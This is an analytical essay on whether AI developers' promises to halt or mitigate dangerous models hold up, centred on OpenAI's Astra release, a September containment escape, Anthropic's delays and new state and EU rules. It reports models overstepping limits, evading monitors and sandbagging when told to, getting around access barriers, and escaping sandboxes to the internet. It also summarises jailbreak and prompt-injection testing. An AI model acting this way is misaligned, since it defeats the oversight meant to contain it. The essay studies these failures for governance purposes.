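1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they must be improving 2 to 3 times as fast to double the total.
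2. Better methods come from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, a given speed-up in methods requires the square of that speed-up in work, or 4 to 9 times as much.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so after some months of faster progress the figure may be nearer 10.

Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12. The agreement with Cotra's estimate is encouraging, but hers is very uncertain, and the staff's is the sort of self-report METR had criticised in May.

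Early in November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and days later it declared the threshold met on the basis of expectation. As Zinner observes, the declaration is compatible with Anthropic's view that its newest model fell short, because the declaration was about where its research was heading, not about that one model.

A forecast can give earlier warning than a measurement, because nobody can measure a change in the rate of progress until some time has passed. METR's estimate drew on a year of scores, and in that year Anthropic had made roughly two years' worth of progress at the old rate. But outsiders cannot check a forecast against a test result, and a company that did not want to cross a threshold could lower its forecast.

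Anthropic's declaration does not show that it would have made the same finding under its old policy, because the declaration did not by itself oblige it to stop, and investors may well have seen faster research as good news. Future crossings may be even harder to confirm. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that METR was finding the relevant abilities harder to measure.

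### What a wrong answer costs

When tests are unreliable, a developer has to choose which mistakes to risk. Suppose that one in ten models like Larch has really crossed a threshold. A test detects 80 per cent of the real crossings but also gives a false alarm for 10 per cent of the models that have not crossed. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have crossed, and the test flags 80 of them. It also flags 90 of the other 900. If the test flags Larch, the chance that it has really crossed is

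80 ÷ (80 + 90) = 47 per cent.

If the developer halts every time the test is positive, more than half of the halts will be mistakes, even though the test is quite good. The assumed losses are the same as before: 1,000 from a real crossing if nobody responds, 200 from a halt, which removes the whole danger, and 10 from mitigations, which remove half of it. The table shows the developer's average gain or loss from each response, compared with doing nothing.

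| What the developer knows | Chance of a real crossing | Halt | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test was positive | 47% | Gains 271 | Gains 225 |
| Nobody has run the test | 10% | Loses 100 | Gains 40 |
| The test was negative | 2.4% | Loses 176 | Gains 2 |

After a positive test, halting is slightly better than deploying with mitigations. Without a positive test, only mitigations are worthwhile, and they are barely so after a negative test. Anthropic's decision about Opus 4 fits this pattern, since a suspicion could justify a classifier but not a long halt.

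The cost of a halt also gives a developer a reason to make its test less sensitive. Suppose it raises the score needed for a positive result, so that the test catches only 50 per cent of real crossings but gives false alarms for only 2 per cent of the other models. The test now flags 68 models instead of 170. Under a stop rule, this saves the company 102 halts, worth 20,400, but the test misses 30 more real crossings, with a loss of 30,000. Society is worse off overall, but a company that counts only a quarter of the loss, or 7,500, comes out well ahead.

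Under a mitigation rule, raising the score would save the company only 1,020. The 30 missed crossings would add 15,000 in harm, because mitigations would have removed only half of the danger. A company that counted just a quarter of that harm, or 3,750, would still do better to keep the more sensitive test. But if mitigations removed only a twentieth of the danger, the same company would prefer the less sensitive test under this rule too.

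Supporters of stop rules can reply that suspicion can also justify a stop if the stop is short. The developer could pause each of the 170 flagged models, at a cost of 5 each, and run a second test that is as accurate as the first but makes independent mistakes. The second test would flag 64 of the 80 real crossings and only 9 of the 90 false alarms. If the developer began long halts only for models that were flagged again, it would impose 73 instead of 170, and each would have an 88 per cent chance of being justified. The 97 models that passed the second test would still include 16 real crossings, or about one in six, so the developer should put mitigations on all 97 before carrying on.

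The reply works only if the second test is different from the first and quick. Another set of exam questions would probably repeat the first set's mistakes, because a model that knows the textbooks but cannot help a beginner would pass both. Better tests take longer. Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks in the laboratory, plus time for recruitment and analysis, and METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. Amodei's recommended wait of 60 to 90 days would be about long enough for an assessment like METR's. Developers could shorten the pause by recruiting volunteers and giving assessors access before the first test comes back positive.

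## What developers did when models became dangerous enough

The halt clause in OpenAI's 2025 framework had its first real test in August 2026. OpenAI had promised to stop developing any model that reached the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. It expected to revise the framework before it had such a model, but it had not done so by the time it developed Astra. OpenAI paused some of the work on Astra, continued the rest, and released the model 27 days after first announcing that it might be Critical. Later that autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some training when no threshold clearly required it, which makes it possible to compare what companies do with and without a stop rule.

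### Twenty-seven days from suspicion to release

OpenAI's staff tested Astra over a few days in early August and concluded on the night of the 6th that they could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI announced this the next day, although it had only committed in its framework to publishing results for major releases. It said it would pause any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also monitored the model wherever it acted through software tools, and planned to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test it. It did not say it would stop training altogether. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the company was pausing "some portions" of its work and still intended to release the model.

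On 18 August, OpenAI reported that it had paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It restarted that run on 28 August, confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical, and released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

### The evidence that Astra was Critical

Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks from publicly known software flaws. This was weak evidence, because the model might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws in web browser software, all made public only that summer. Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and needed far less text. During the test it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

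In expert-led assessments, Astra then found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, both well protected, and turned them into working attacks. These results are more directly relevant to the threshold, which concerns such flaws.

Read literally, one of the threshold's two tests requires working attacks on "many" well-protected critical systems, but OpenAI's public evidence covers only one browser and one operating system in detail. A company that wanted to avoid a halt could have cited the word "many" and rated Astra as High, a rating that carries no halt clause. OpenAI instead used the discretion its framework allows and judged the evidence as a whole.

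The confirmation on 1 September put little burden on OpenAI, because it thought its safeguards were ready by then. The finding of 7 August is better evidence of good faith, because it made work on Astra slower and more expensive while the company was still unsure.

### Which pauses the threshold caused

OpenAI had two reasons to slow down that summer. In July its models had broken into systems at Hugging Face during internal tests, and in August it found that Astra might be Critical. Astra was not involved in the break-in, so only the second reason relates to the halt clause. The table groups the measures by the reason OpenAI gave.

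| What OpenAI stopped or delayed | Reason given | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Running its leading models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face breach | Case by case, as staff cleared each task |
| Some reinforcement learning on models meant for release, including some of Astra's training | The Hugging Face breach | After two weeks |
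| Work on Astra that did not meet the new security controls | The finding of 7 August | As each task met the controls; many had not by 18 August |
| The largest run of reinforcement learning, for future versions of Astra | A need for higher safety and security standards, after both events | 28 August |
| The release of Astra | A need for stronger protections against misuse and unauthorised actions | 3 September |

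The two-week pause got the most attention and is the easiest to mistake for the promised halt, but it would probably have happened even if the framework had contained no thresholds. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) links it to the Hugging Face hack, and OpenAI's own account of 1 September also attributes it to that breach. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) dates the company's first halt to July, which would mean it began before OpenAI suspected Astra of being Critical.

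OpenAI had good reason to pause after the breach. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, nobody was monitoring the model that broke out, because the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI later tested the safeguards on its released products and concluded that they would have prevented the incident, so its customers were using better-protected models than its researchers were.

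The threshold had narrower effects. After the finding of 7 August, OpenAI extended the monitoring it had introduced since the breach to every use of Astra with tools. It also applied its strictest security to all work on Astra and paused work that did not meet that standard. The safety lead, Mia Glaese, told reporters on 18 August that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal".

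OpenAI called the number of paused tasks "significant" but did not say what share of Astra's training they made up. It also told reporters that the new measures were more than a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. That may be true, but a company in this position would want its measures to look planned rather than prompted by an accident.

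### How well the safeguards worked

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI wanted to guard against two ways the model could cause a severe cyberattack. A malicious customer could use it to attack well-protected systems, or the model could do harm without anyone asking it to.

To test the first route, OpenAI tried to get Astra to help with forbidden cyber work by means of jailbreaks. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. The share that succeeded therefore fell from about two in five to one in twelve. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed was

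1 − 0.915¹⁰ = 59 per cent for Astra, and 1 − 0.59¹⁰ = 99.5 per cent for Sol.

Real attempts are not independent, because a request that fails once will often fail again. An attacker also has to get past more than the model's own refusals, because OpenAI runs classifiers on top of the model and applies stricter limits to accounts that look risky.

The comparison with Sol may also be too flattering. OpenAI reports a similar set of jailbreak tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and says it expected the older models to do badly because it had designed the attacks to break those models. To check whether Astra had only learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI produced half of the prompts with an automated attacker that it had not used in Astra's training. Astra still refused at high rates. When OpenAI announced the 91.5 per cent figure, it did not say what score would have been too low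 for release.

Gray Swan, a security company, tested Astra with 1,810 attacks that hide instructions in a web page or file to hijack a model working for someone else. With up to 15 attempts at each scenario, the attacks succeeded in an estimated 8.5 per cent of cases against Astra and 27.0 per cent against Sol. This is useful independent evidence that Astra is harder to hijack than Sol, but it is of little help in judging whether a malicious customer could get Astra to plan an attack.

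OpenAI also limited who could use the model's most dangerous skills. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the public version can review and repair code but refuses to write an attack that demonstrates a flaw. A small group of testers got fuller access first, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other defenders through a programme called Daybreak. Withholding some of what made Astra Critical makes the public release easier to justify, provided that the refusals and classifiers work, because the model still has those abilities.

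For the second route, OpenAI built a test that resembled the Hugging Face incident. It gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and left a tempting target in the surrounding test system that they were not supposed to attack. Sol, running at its highest effort without its usual safeguards, seriously tried to attack that target in about 55 per cent of cases, while Astra never did. After Astra's training had finished, staff built another test in which a model met a barrier, such as a denied request for access. Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64 per cent of cases and Astra in 19 per cent.

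Astra was clearly an improvement, but a model that ignores nearly one in five warnings is not reliable, even if most of the warnings in this test were about minor matters. Six days after the release, OpenAI updated the system card to caution that a test without failures does not show that a model will behave well elsewhere. OpenAI also pointed to signs that Astra can tell when it is being tested.

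Monitoring was supposed to catch whatever the model's training did not prevent, but Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. The monitors rely partly on the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over this text and was less likely to include incriminating details. When testers told it to underperform on purpose, it could do so without detection. When they asked it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors.

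OpenAI says these failures mostly occurred when testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, and that Astra is less prone than Sol to breaking rules. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had told reporters in August that the company designs its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions. Under OpenAI's framework, however, if a model at the High or Critical level proves able to undermine its safeguards, the case for those safeguards must hold up despite that ability. OpenAI's public argument relies heavily on Astra being unlikely to use it. Refusals, classifiers and access limits would still stop many attacks, but they would help less against a model that was acting on its own and could avoid suspicion.

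### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

The answer depends on when OpenAI's duty to halt began and when it ended. It began either on 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, or on 1 September, when OpenAI confirmed that it was. The framework's table links the halt to a model that has the capability, while another passage calls for extra safeguards during development if OpenAI only forecasts that a model will reach the Critical level. The duty ended when OpenAI had "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which could also have been on any of several dates.

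| When OpenAI had specified the safeguards | If the duty began on 7 August | If the duty began on 1 September |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August, when it listed stricter controls | Kept | Kept |
| 28 August, when it had set new requirements for its largest run | Broken by the smaller-scale training on Astra in the preceding 21 days | Kept |
| 1 September, when it published what a model like Astra requires | Broken by that training and by restarting the largest run | Kept |

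OpenAI did not publish anything called a Critical standard before work continued. Its list of 7 August included isolated test environments, encrypted weights, restricted internet access and more monitoring, but no measure of how good they had to be. OpenAI came closest to setting a standard on 1 September, four days after the large run had restarted, when it wrote that its safeguards must "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra for the dangerous tasks in the threshold, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. It did not say how staff would know that they had reached this goal. The Next Web complained in August that the only number anyone could hold OpenAI to was the 20 per cent of extra computing power that it uses for monitoring. That figure is an estimate of the computing power used and does not measure how well the safeguards work.

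However, the word in the clause is "specified", not "published". OpenAI may have had a detailed internal standard by 7 August or soon after, which would have kept its promise on any reading of the clause, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

There is a good case that OpenAI did what the clause was meant to make it do. It told the public about its suspicion within a day, paused work that was not secure enough, and delayed the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, called the pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models.

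A complete halt would also have prevented some of the work that made Astra safer. Training a model to refuse more requests is development, and the 2025 clause lacks the exemption for safety work that OpenAI's 2023 framework had. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority when it moved tasks into the more secure environments. If it had taken "halt" literally, Astra might have stayed as easy to jailbreak as it was in early August.

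That defence does not cover the largest training run. OpenAI intended that run for future versions of Astra, so it was at least partly meant to produce a more capable successor to a model that might already be Critical. OpenAI restarted it before confirming Astra's level and before publishing what the level required. Critics can also point out that in July OpenAI dissolved the preparedness team, which had been in charge of the framework. The company has described that as streamlining ahead of a possible stock market listing, according to The Next Web.

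OpenAI had expected to update the framework before the model arrived, but it announced a rewrite only afterwards, on 18 August. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, OpenAI wrote that it was still "working on a framework", and there is no sign that it had published a new version by early December. The delay matters more than most missed deadlines because OpenAI had put off the hardest part, deciding what counts as adequate protection at the Critical level. It then had to decide within weeks, with a finished model waiting for release.

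The right-hand column of the table also shows a weakness in the clause. If the duty begins only when the company confirms a crossing, the company can keep gathering evidence until its safeguards are ready, then announce the crossing and the safeguards together without ever halting. OpenAI did not fully exploit this, because it acted on its suspicion, but it confirmed the crossing only two days before the release.

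OpenAI probably kept its promise as worded. But anyone who took "halt further development" to mean that work on a Critical model would stop was wrong. In practice, the clause let each piece of work continue once OpenAI judged its mitigations good enough, and OpenAI stopped the pieces that fell short. That can be a sensible way to manage a dangerous model if the company judges well. Within three weeks of the release, OpenAI's containment of one of its models proved weaker than the company had thought.

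### OpenAI stops again in September

On 20 September, an internal research model was working on a search task in a training environment that was supposed to have no live internet access, only a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering and used it to contact a public chatbot for help with a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The system should then have shut the run down automatically but didn't, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

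A month earlier, OpenAI had told staff to pause an activity if they could not dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. If this alert was top-priority, they took about five times that long. In August, OpenAI had also described network controls it had designed so that a single compromise would not let a model onto the internet, but in September one gap seems to have been enough to do so.

IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but the second held, and the monitors worked quickly. The failure came after detection. The safety case depended just as much on the off switch working, but had not addressed whether it would.

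OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause was to last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked the system further to look for other gaps. It also decided not to resume training the model that had escaped, and to start a new run with better alignment training. That meant discarding the results of at least some of the computing power it had already used, which it does not appear to have done with Astra.

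As in August, the causes are hard to separate. OpenAI announced the wider pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Condon's headline connects the pause to those agents, but OpenAI's incident report attributes it to the escape of 20 September. Public pressure may still have affected the scope of the pause.

The September pause was broader than anything OpenAI did in response to finding that Astra was Critical, yet no capability threshold had triggered it. One explanation is that a capability finding shows that a model would be dangerous without good protections, whereas an escape shows that the protections are inadequate. OpenAI could hardly dispute that evidence when its own model had turned up on the internet. Another explanation is that the pause was easier to end, because OpenAI had a specific gap to close and knew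 how to test whether it had closed it.

The pause was over by 1 October, so it lasted eleven days at most, and it did not affect OpenAI's products. On 29 September, while training was still paused, the company added a section to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. OpenAI had stopped building new models but was extending the uses of one it had already released, which is the reverse of withholding a model. This makes some sense, because the released model had been through safety training and the research model may not have been. But even a broad halt in training can leave most of a company's income untouched.

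OpenAI described its new set-up three weeks after work had resumed. Training now runs without live internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the new containment. The models found ways to break out of hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new paths and pass messages between supposedly isolated tasks. It is reassuring that OpenAI looked for these weaknesses itself, but less so that there were so many kinds after it had already strengthened the same defences in August.

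By November, OpenAI had a central system that could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The system directly addresses the failure of 20 September, but it depends on someone giving the order.

### Safety cases before training continues

The September escape also led OpenAI to propose a different kind of rule. On 28 September, during the pause, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing *any* frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, covering technical safeguards, operating practices and how the company investigates misbehaviour by its models.

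The halt clause lets work on a model continue by default until the model reaches a capability threshold, whereas under the new guideline a training run would continue only if staff had made the argument for it, however capable the model was. The company would not first have to decide whether a model could attack "many" systems or only two. It would also notice sooner when an assumption in its argument had failed, and could stop for that reason, as it did in September.

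OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. By November it had introduced safety cases, and it required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff and again before release. The effect of these reviews depends on how often they stop a model from moving forward. If OpenAI's staff write the safety case and its leaders approve it, a weak one could become a form that teams fill in before doing what they had already planned.

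### What Anthropic did without a threshold

In April 2026, five months before Astra, Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview for similar reasons. It offered the model only to selected organisations for defensive security work, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's scaling policy did not clearly require this, since the thresholds in version 3.0 cover weapons, sabotage and the automation of AI research, but not cyberattacks.

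Axios suggested in August that Astra might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. Whether Mythos Preview came first depends on what counts as slowing. Anthropic withheld a finished model from most customers, while OpenAI also held back some of the development work. The results for customers differed less than the two companies' policies did. Both companies gave their strongest cyber tools to a small group of defenders first. OpenAI, which had the halt clause, then released a more restricted version of the same model to the public within weeks. Anthropic was more cautious about general release, even though it had no such clause for cyber capabilities.

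The six-week delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November is harder to classify. It came twenty days after the company told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Meeting that threshold can create a duty to delay, but Amodei presented the delay as voluntary, and Anthropic did not claim that the conditions for that duty applied. Meeting the threshold may have made Anthropic's leaders more worried without obliging them to delay.

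Anthropic's six-week delay was longer than OpenAI's pauses of two weeks in the summer and eleven days in September, but the lengths are not quite comparable because OpenAI interrupted work already under way, while Anthropic postponed the start of a run. OpenAI's interruptions left expensive computers idle or forced staff to find other uses for them. Anthropic could plan for the gap and move people to safety work in advance. Postponing a run usually costs less than interrupting one, and it is also safer because the more dangerous model does not exist yet.

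The two companies also chose different ways to end their stops. OpenAI's September pause ended when staff were satisfied that they had fixed a known fault. Anthropic's wait before using a new model to help build the next one lasts a fixed 14 days, so managers cannot shorten it by lowering their standards. But a fixed wait would be a poor response to something like the September escape, because two more weeks would have achieved nothing if staff had not fixed the fault.

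These voluntary stops are evidence that a company will sometimes slow down without a rule forcing it to. They are weaker evidence that rules are unnecessary, because all of them lasted only weeks, and the ones in the autumn came when lawmakers, employees and the heads of both companies were publicly calling for a slower pace. Neither company has yet faced a model that seemed too dangerous to develop and that, after a month or two, nobody knew how to make safe.

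## What could hold a developer to either promise

A promise to stop matters most when keeping it would hurt a company far more than the pauses of 2026 did. Such promises tend to fail because they are time-inconsistent, economists' term for plans that their makers will want to abandon when the time comes to carry them out, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of their examples is a government that would prefer nobody built on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for dams to protect houses there. People expect the government to protect the houses anyway once they exist, so they build, and the government protects them. Its aims never change and it learns nothing new, but its announcement fails because people can foresee what it will want to do later.

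A stop rule has the same problem. By the time Larch, the imaginary biology model, crosses the threshold, the company has already gained most of the goodwill its promise will bring, and halting is expensive. Anyone who foresees this will trust the promise less from the start, however sincere the company is.

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can make a promise believable by arranging to be worse off if they break it. He pointed out that even the "right" to be sued is useful to a company, because without it nobody could rely on its contracts. He later described a clinic in Denver where people addicted to cocaine could deposit a letter confessing their addiction, which the clinic posted if a random test found cocaine. A doctor might address his letter to the state medical board, asking it to revoke his licence. The arrangement worked because the doctor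 could not get the letter back or choose the day of the test. An AI company, by contrast, usually runs its own tests and can rewrite its framework whenever it likes.

### Breaking one rule and stretching the other

A company that wants to escape a stop rule can break it openly, amend it, or argue that it does not apply. It will keep the promise only if stopping would harm it less than any of these. Suppose the harm to the company is 200 from a halt, as in the earlier examples, and 300 from an open breach, through lost trust. If the harm from an amendment is only 60, because the company can publish its reasons and point to its rivals, it will amend the rule.

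A company with a mitigation rule rarely has to go that far, because it can interpret "sufficient" loosely. If proper mitigations cost 10 and weaker ones cost 4, staff can choose the weaker ones and still write that they have minimised the risk. Outsiders would see a model with mitigations either way, but they would notice if a company released a model it had promised to withhold.

As with cheating on a shared stop, the penalty for a breach must exceed the saving divided by the chance of getting caught. Breaking a stop saves the company 200, so if outsiders would notice nine out of ten broken stops, the penalty must be more than 200 ÷ 0.9, or about 222. Thin mitigations save it 6, and if outsiders would notice only one case in twenty, the penalty must be more than 6 ÷ 0.05 = 120. An inspector who caught half of these cases would lower that to 12, but even a perfect inspector could not lower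 the penalty for a broken stop below 200. A mitigation rule therefore mainly needs a good inspector, while a stop rule mainly needs a heavy penalty. A halt in training needs both because it is harder to see than a withheld release.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 shows how hard it can be to establish a breach. It was the first model that Sam Altman said had reached the High level for cybersecurity, and a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken California law by releasing it. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". According to Fortune, OpenAI also considered its framework's wording ambiguous and said that a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify it. The watchdog may have been wrong. But when a company clarifies a rule in the same week it has to apply it, outsiders can hardly tell whether it is clarifying the rule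 or loosening it. A promise to withhold every High model would have avoided this ambiguity.

### How much room the frameworks leave

Stelling and colleagues tried to measure how firm the companies' promises are by scoring twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the whole process. The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent, so even the leader could have improved a great deal by adopting what other companies already did. The most common gaps included the lack of numerical limits on acceptable risk and of capability thresholds for pausing development.

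The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (Winter 2025) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. A panel of independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators across six subjects, including safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI did best, with a C+ each. The institute is not neutral, since it campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but the panel gives the grades.

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examine what each provision of the framework demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses or merely allows, rather than scoring the document. They find that it requests evaluations for only a small minority of the risks in a large public catalogue, encourages the deployment of models with "medium" capabilities for severe harm, and allows the chief executive to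 deploy more dangerous ones.

The title is accurate if "guarantee" means that no one at OpenAI could set a safeguard aside lawfully or under company procedure. Most company policies would fail that strict standard. The tests that the framework requires of safeguards still have some value, even if an executive can overrule the staff who run them.

Ratings like these make it easier to notice when a company weakens the wording of its commitments, but they are much less useful for checking whether it kept them. A company could get full marks for setting a numerical limit and then measure its models badly.

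### State laws on following a published framework

California's SB 53 supplies some of the legal force that Schelling had in mind. It requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer is large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, and the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes the same duty. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

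The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is legally binding.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code, backed by the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must follow | Its own published framework | Its own published framework | The Code's procedure, with risk limits the company sets |
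| What it must do after changing its framework | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days | The same | Send the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who can bring a case | The state's attorney general | The state's attorney general | The European Commission |
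| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 for fines |

Under both state laws, a framework must describe the company's thresholds, its mitigations, and how it reviews them before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company. Neither law sets the thresholds or requires a framework to include a halt. A stop rule therefore binds a company only if the company chose to write one, and its lawyers now have a reason to advise against writing one. New York may be able to limit vagueness somewhat better than California, because its law requires companies to describe their approach "in detail" and, as the law firm Davis Polk notes, a state regulator can write further rules.

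The provision on amendments is weak because, read literally, it lets a company change its framework first and tell the public up to 30 days later. OpenAI took 27 days from first suspecting that Astra was Critical to releasing it. A company in that position could loosen its rule on the first day, release the model under the new rule, and still have three days left to publish the change. A court might hold the company to the version on its website at the time, but the provision doesn't clearly require this.

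Kydland and Prescott recommended nearly the reverse for economic policy. They wanted rules simple enough for anyone to see a breach, and suggested that new rules take effect only after two years. That delay would be far too long for AI, where Anthropic and others have had good reasons to revise their policies. But a law could require six months' notice for any change that loosens a company's framework and no notice for a change that tightens it. If a model then proved dangerous, the company would usually have to deal with it under the old rule.

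The fines would not hold a company to an expensive stop. Suppose that halting Larch for 180 days costs $2 billion and the company trains it anyway. If courts counted each day as a separate violation, which is far from certain, the most it could owe would be $180 million in California and $538 million in New York, together a little over a third of the cost of the halt. If they counted the whole episode as one violation, the most it could owe across both states would be $2 million. The fines matter more for mitigations, because a company often saves less by weakening them than by skipping a stop, but the state would first have to discover the violation.

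### Which promise the law covers

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a halt clause, but its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for regulators, does not. OpenAI describes the latter as its framework under California's law and as the public summary of the framework it keeps for the EU Code. When it published the document in May 2026, OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework included practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

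The highest level for cyberattacks in the new document uses almost the same words as the Critical threshold that Astra crossed, but reaching it has different consequences. If the residual risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI will not deploy the model until further mitigations "sufficiently minimize risk". If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved for continued development and internal use". This implies that development needs approval, but the document contains no instruction to halt. It mostly applies to models that OpenAI has already deployed outside the company, and covers internal models only in some cases, where they might get around human oversight.

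So the promise to "halt further development" probably falls outside the legal duty to comply. A state could argue otherwise, because OpenAI writes that the two documents together describe its practices, and California defines a framework broadly enough to cover both. California also forbids materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. That could apply to a developer that advertised a halt it did not intend to carry out. But the company has a defence if the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time, so a promise sincerely meant and later abandoned would often qualify.

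Williams and Freund mention that Anthropic has likewise published a separate compliance framework for its legal obligations. Keeping the documents separate lets a company keep ambitious goals without making each one a legal liability. It also leaves the most demanding promises voluntary, as they were before the laws passed.

### California takes OpenAI to court

California's first big case against a frontier developer came after an accident and does not appear to rest mainly on SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, while also monitoring whether the wider industry obeys California law, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November.

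The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its containment was too weak. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

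The injunction Bonta is asking for matters more than the fines. A judge who granted it could order OpenAI to change how it tests its models or to stop testing them in a particular way. Unlike a company's own policy, a court order stays in force until the judge changes it. But courts are slow, and this case began four months after the break-in, so a lawsuit could more easily hold a company to a stop lasting years than to one lasting weeks.

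The case also shows how hard it is to inspect mitigations, even with legal powers. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports the state's claim that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. SB 53 should make some of this evidence easier to get, since large developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law's duty to report incidents is narrow. A developer must report a loss of control that causes death or injury. If the model only breaks into another company's computers, the developer has to report it only when it meets another part of the law's definition of an incident, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe.

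### The EU's condition for proceeding

The EU Code comes closest to a general stop rule backed by a regulator. Signatories agree to develop, sell or use a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks (large-scale harms to the public) are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must act before it proceeds. It can add mitigations and reassess the model, and where necessary it must restrict the model, withdraw it or keep it off the market.

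The Code's rule covers development, and a company cannot avoid it by leaving out the word "halt". Its weakness is that each company defines what is acceptable. OpenAI's governance framework relies on a "holistic judgment" about the evidence, again without a number. The Code therefore applies as widely as a strict stop rule, but its standard is as flexible as that of a mitigation rule.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can challenge a lenient judgement by demanding documents, testing a model itself, or requiring a company to restrict or recall the model. For a company with €20 billion in annual sales, the largest fine would be €600 million, which is enough to make weak mitigations unprofitable if the Commission can detect them. The Commission has less power over training, because the Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025,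 though it still has to comply with the Act.

### Assessors inside the company

An outside assessor working within a company could see much of what a regulator has to ask for. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that assessors examine at least how a company monitors its AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. It also recommends continuous access, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear way to escalate serious findings.

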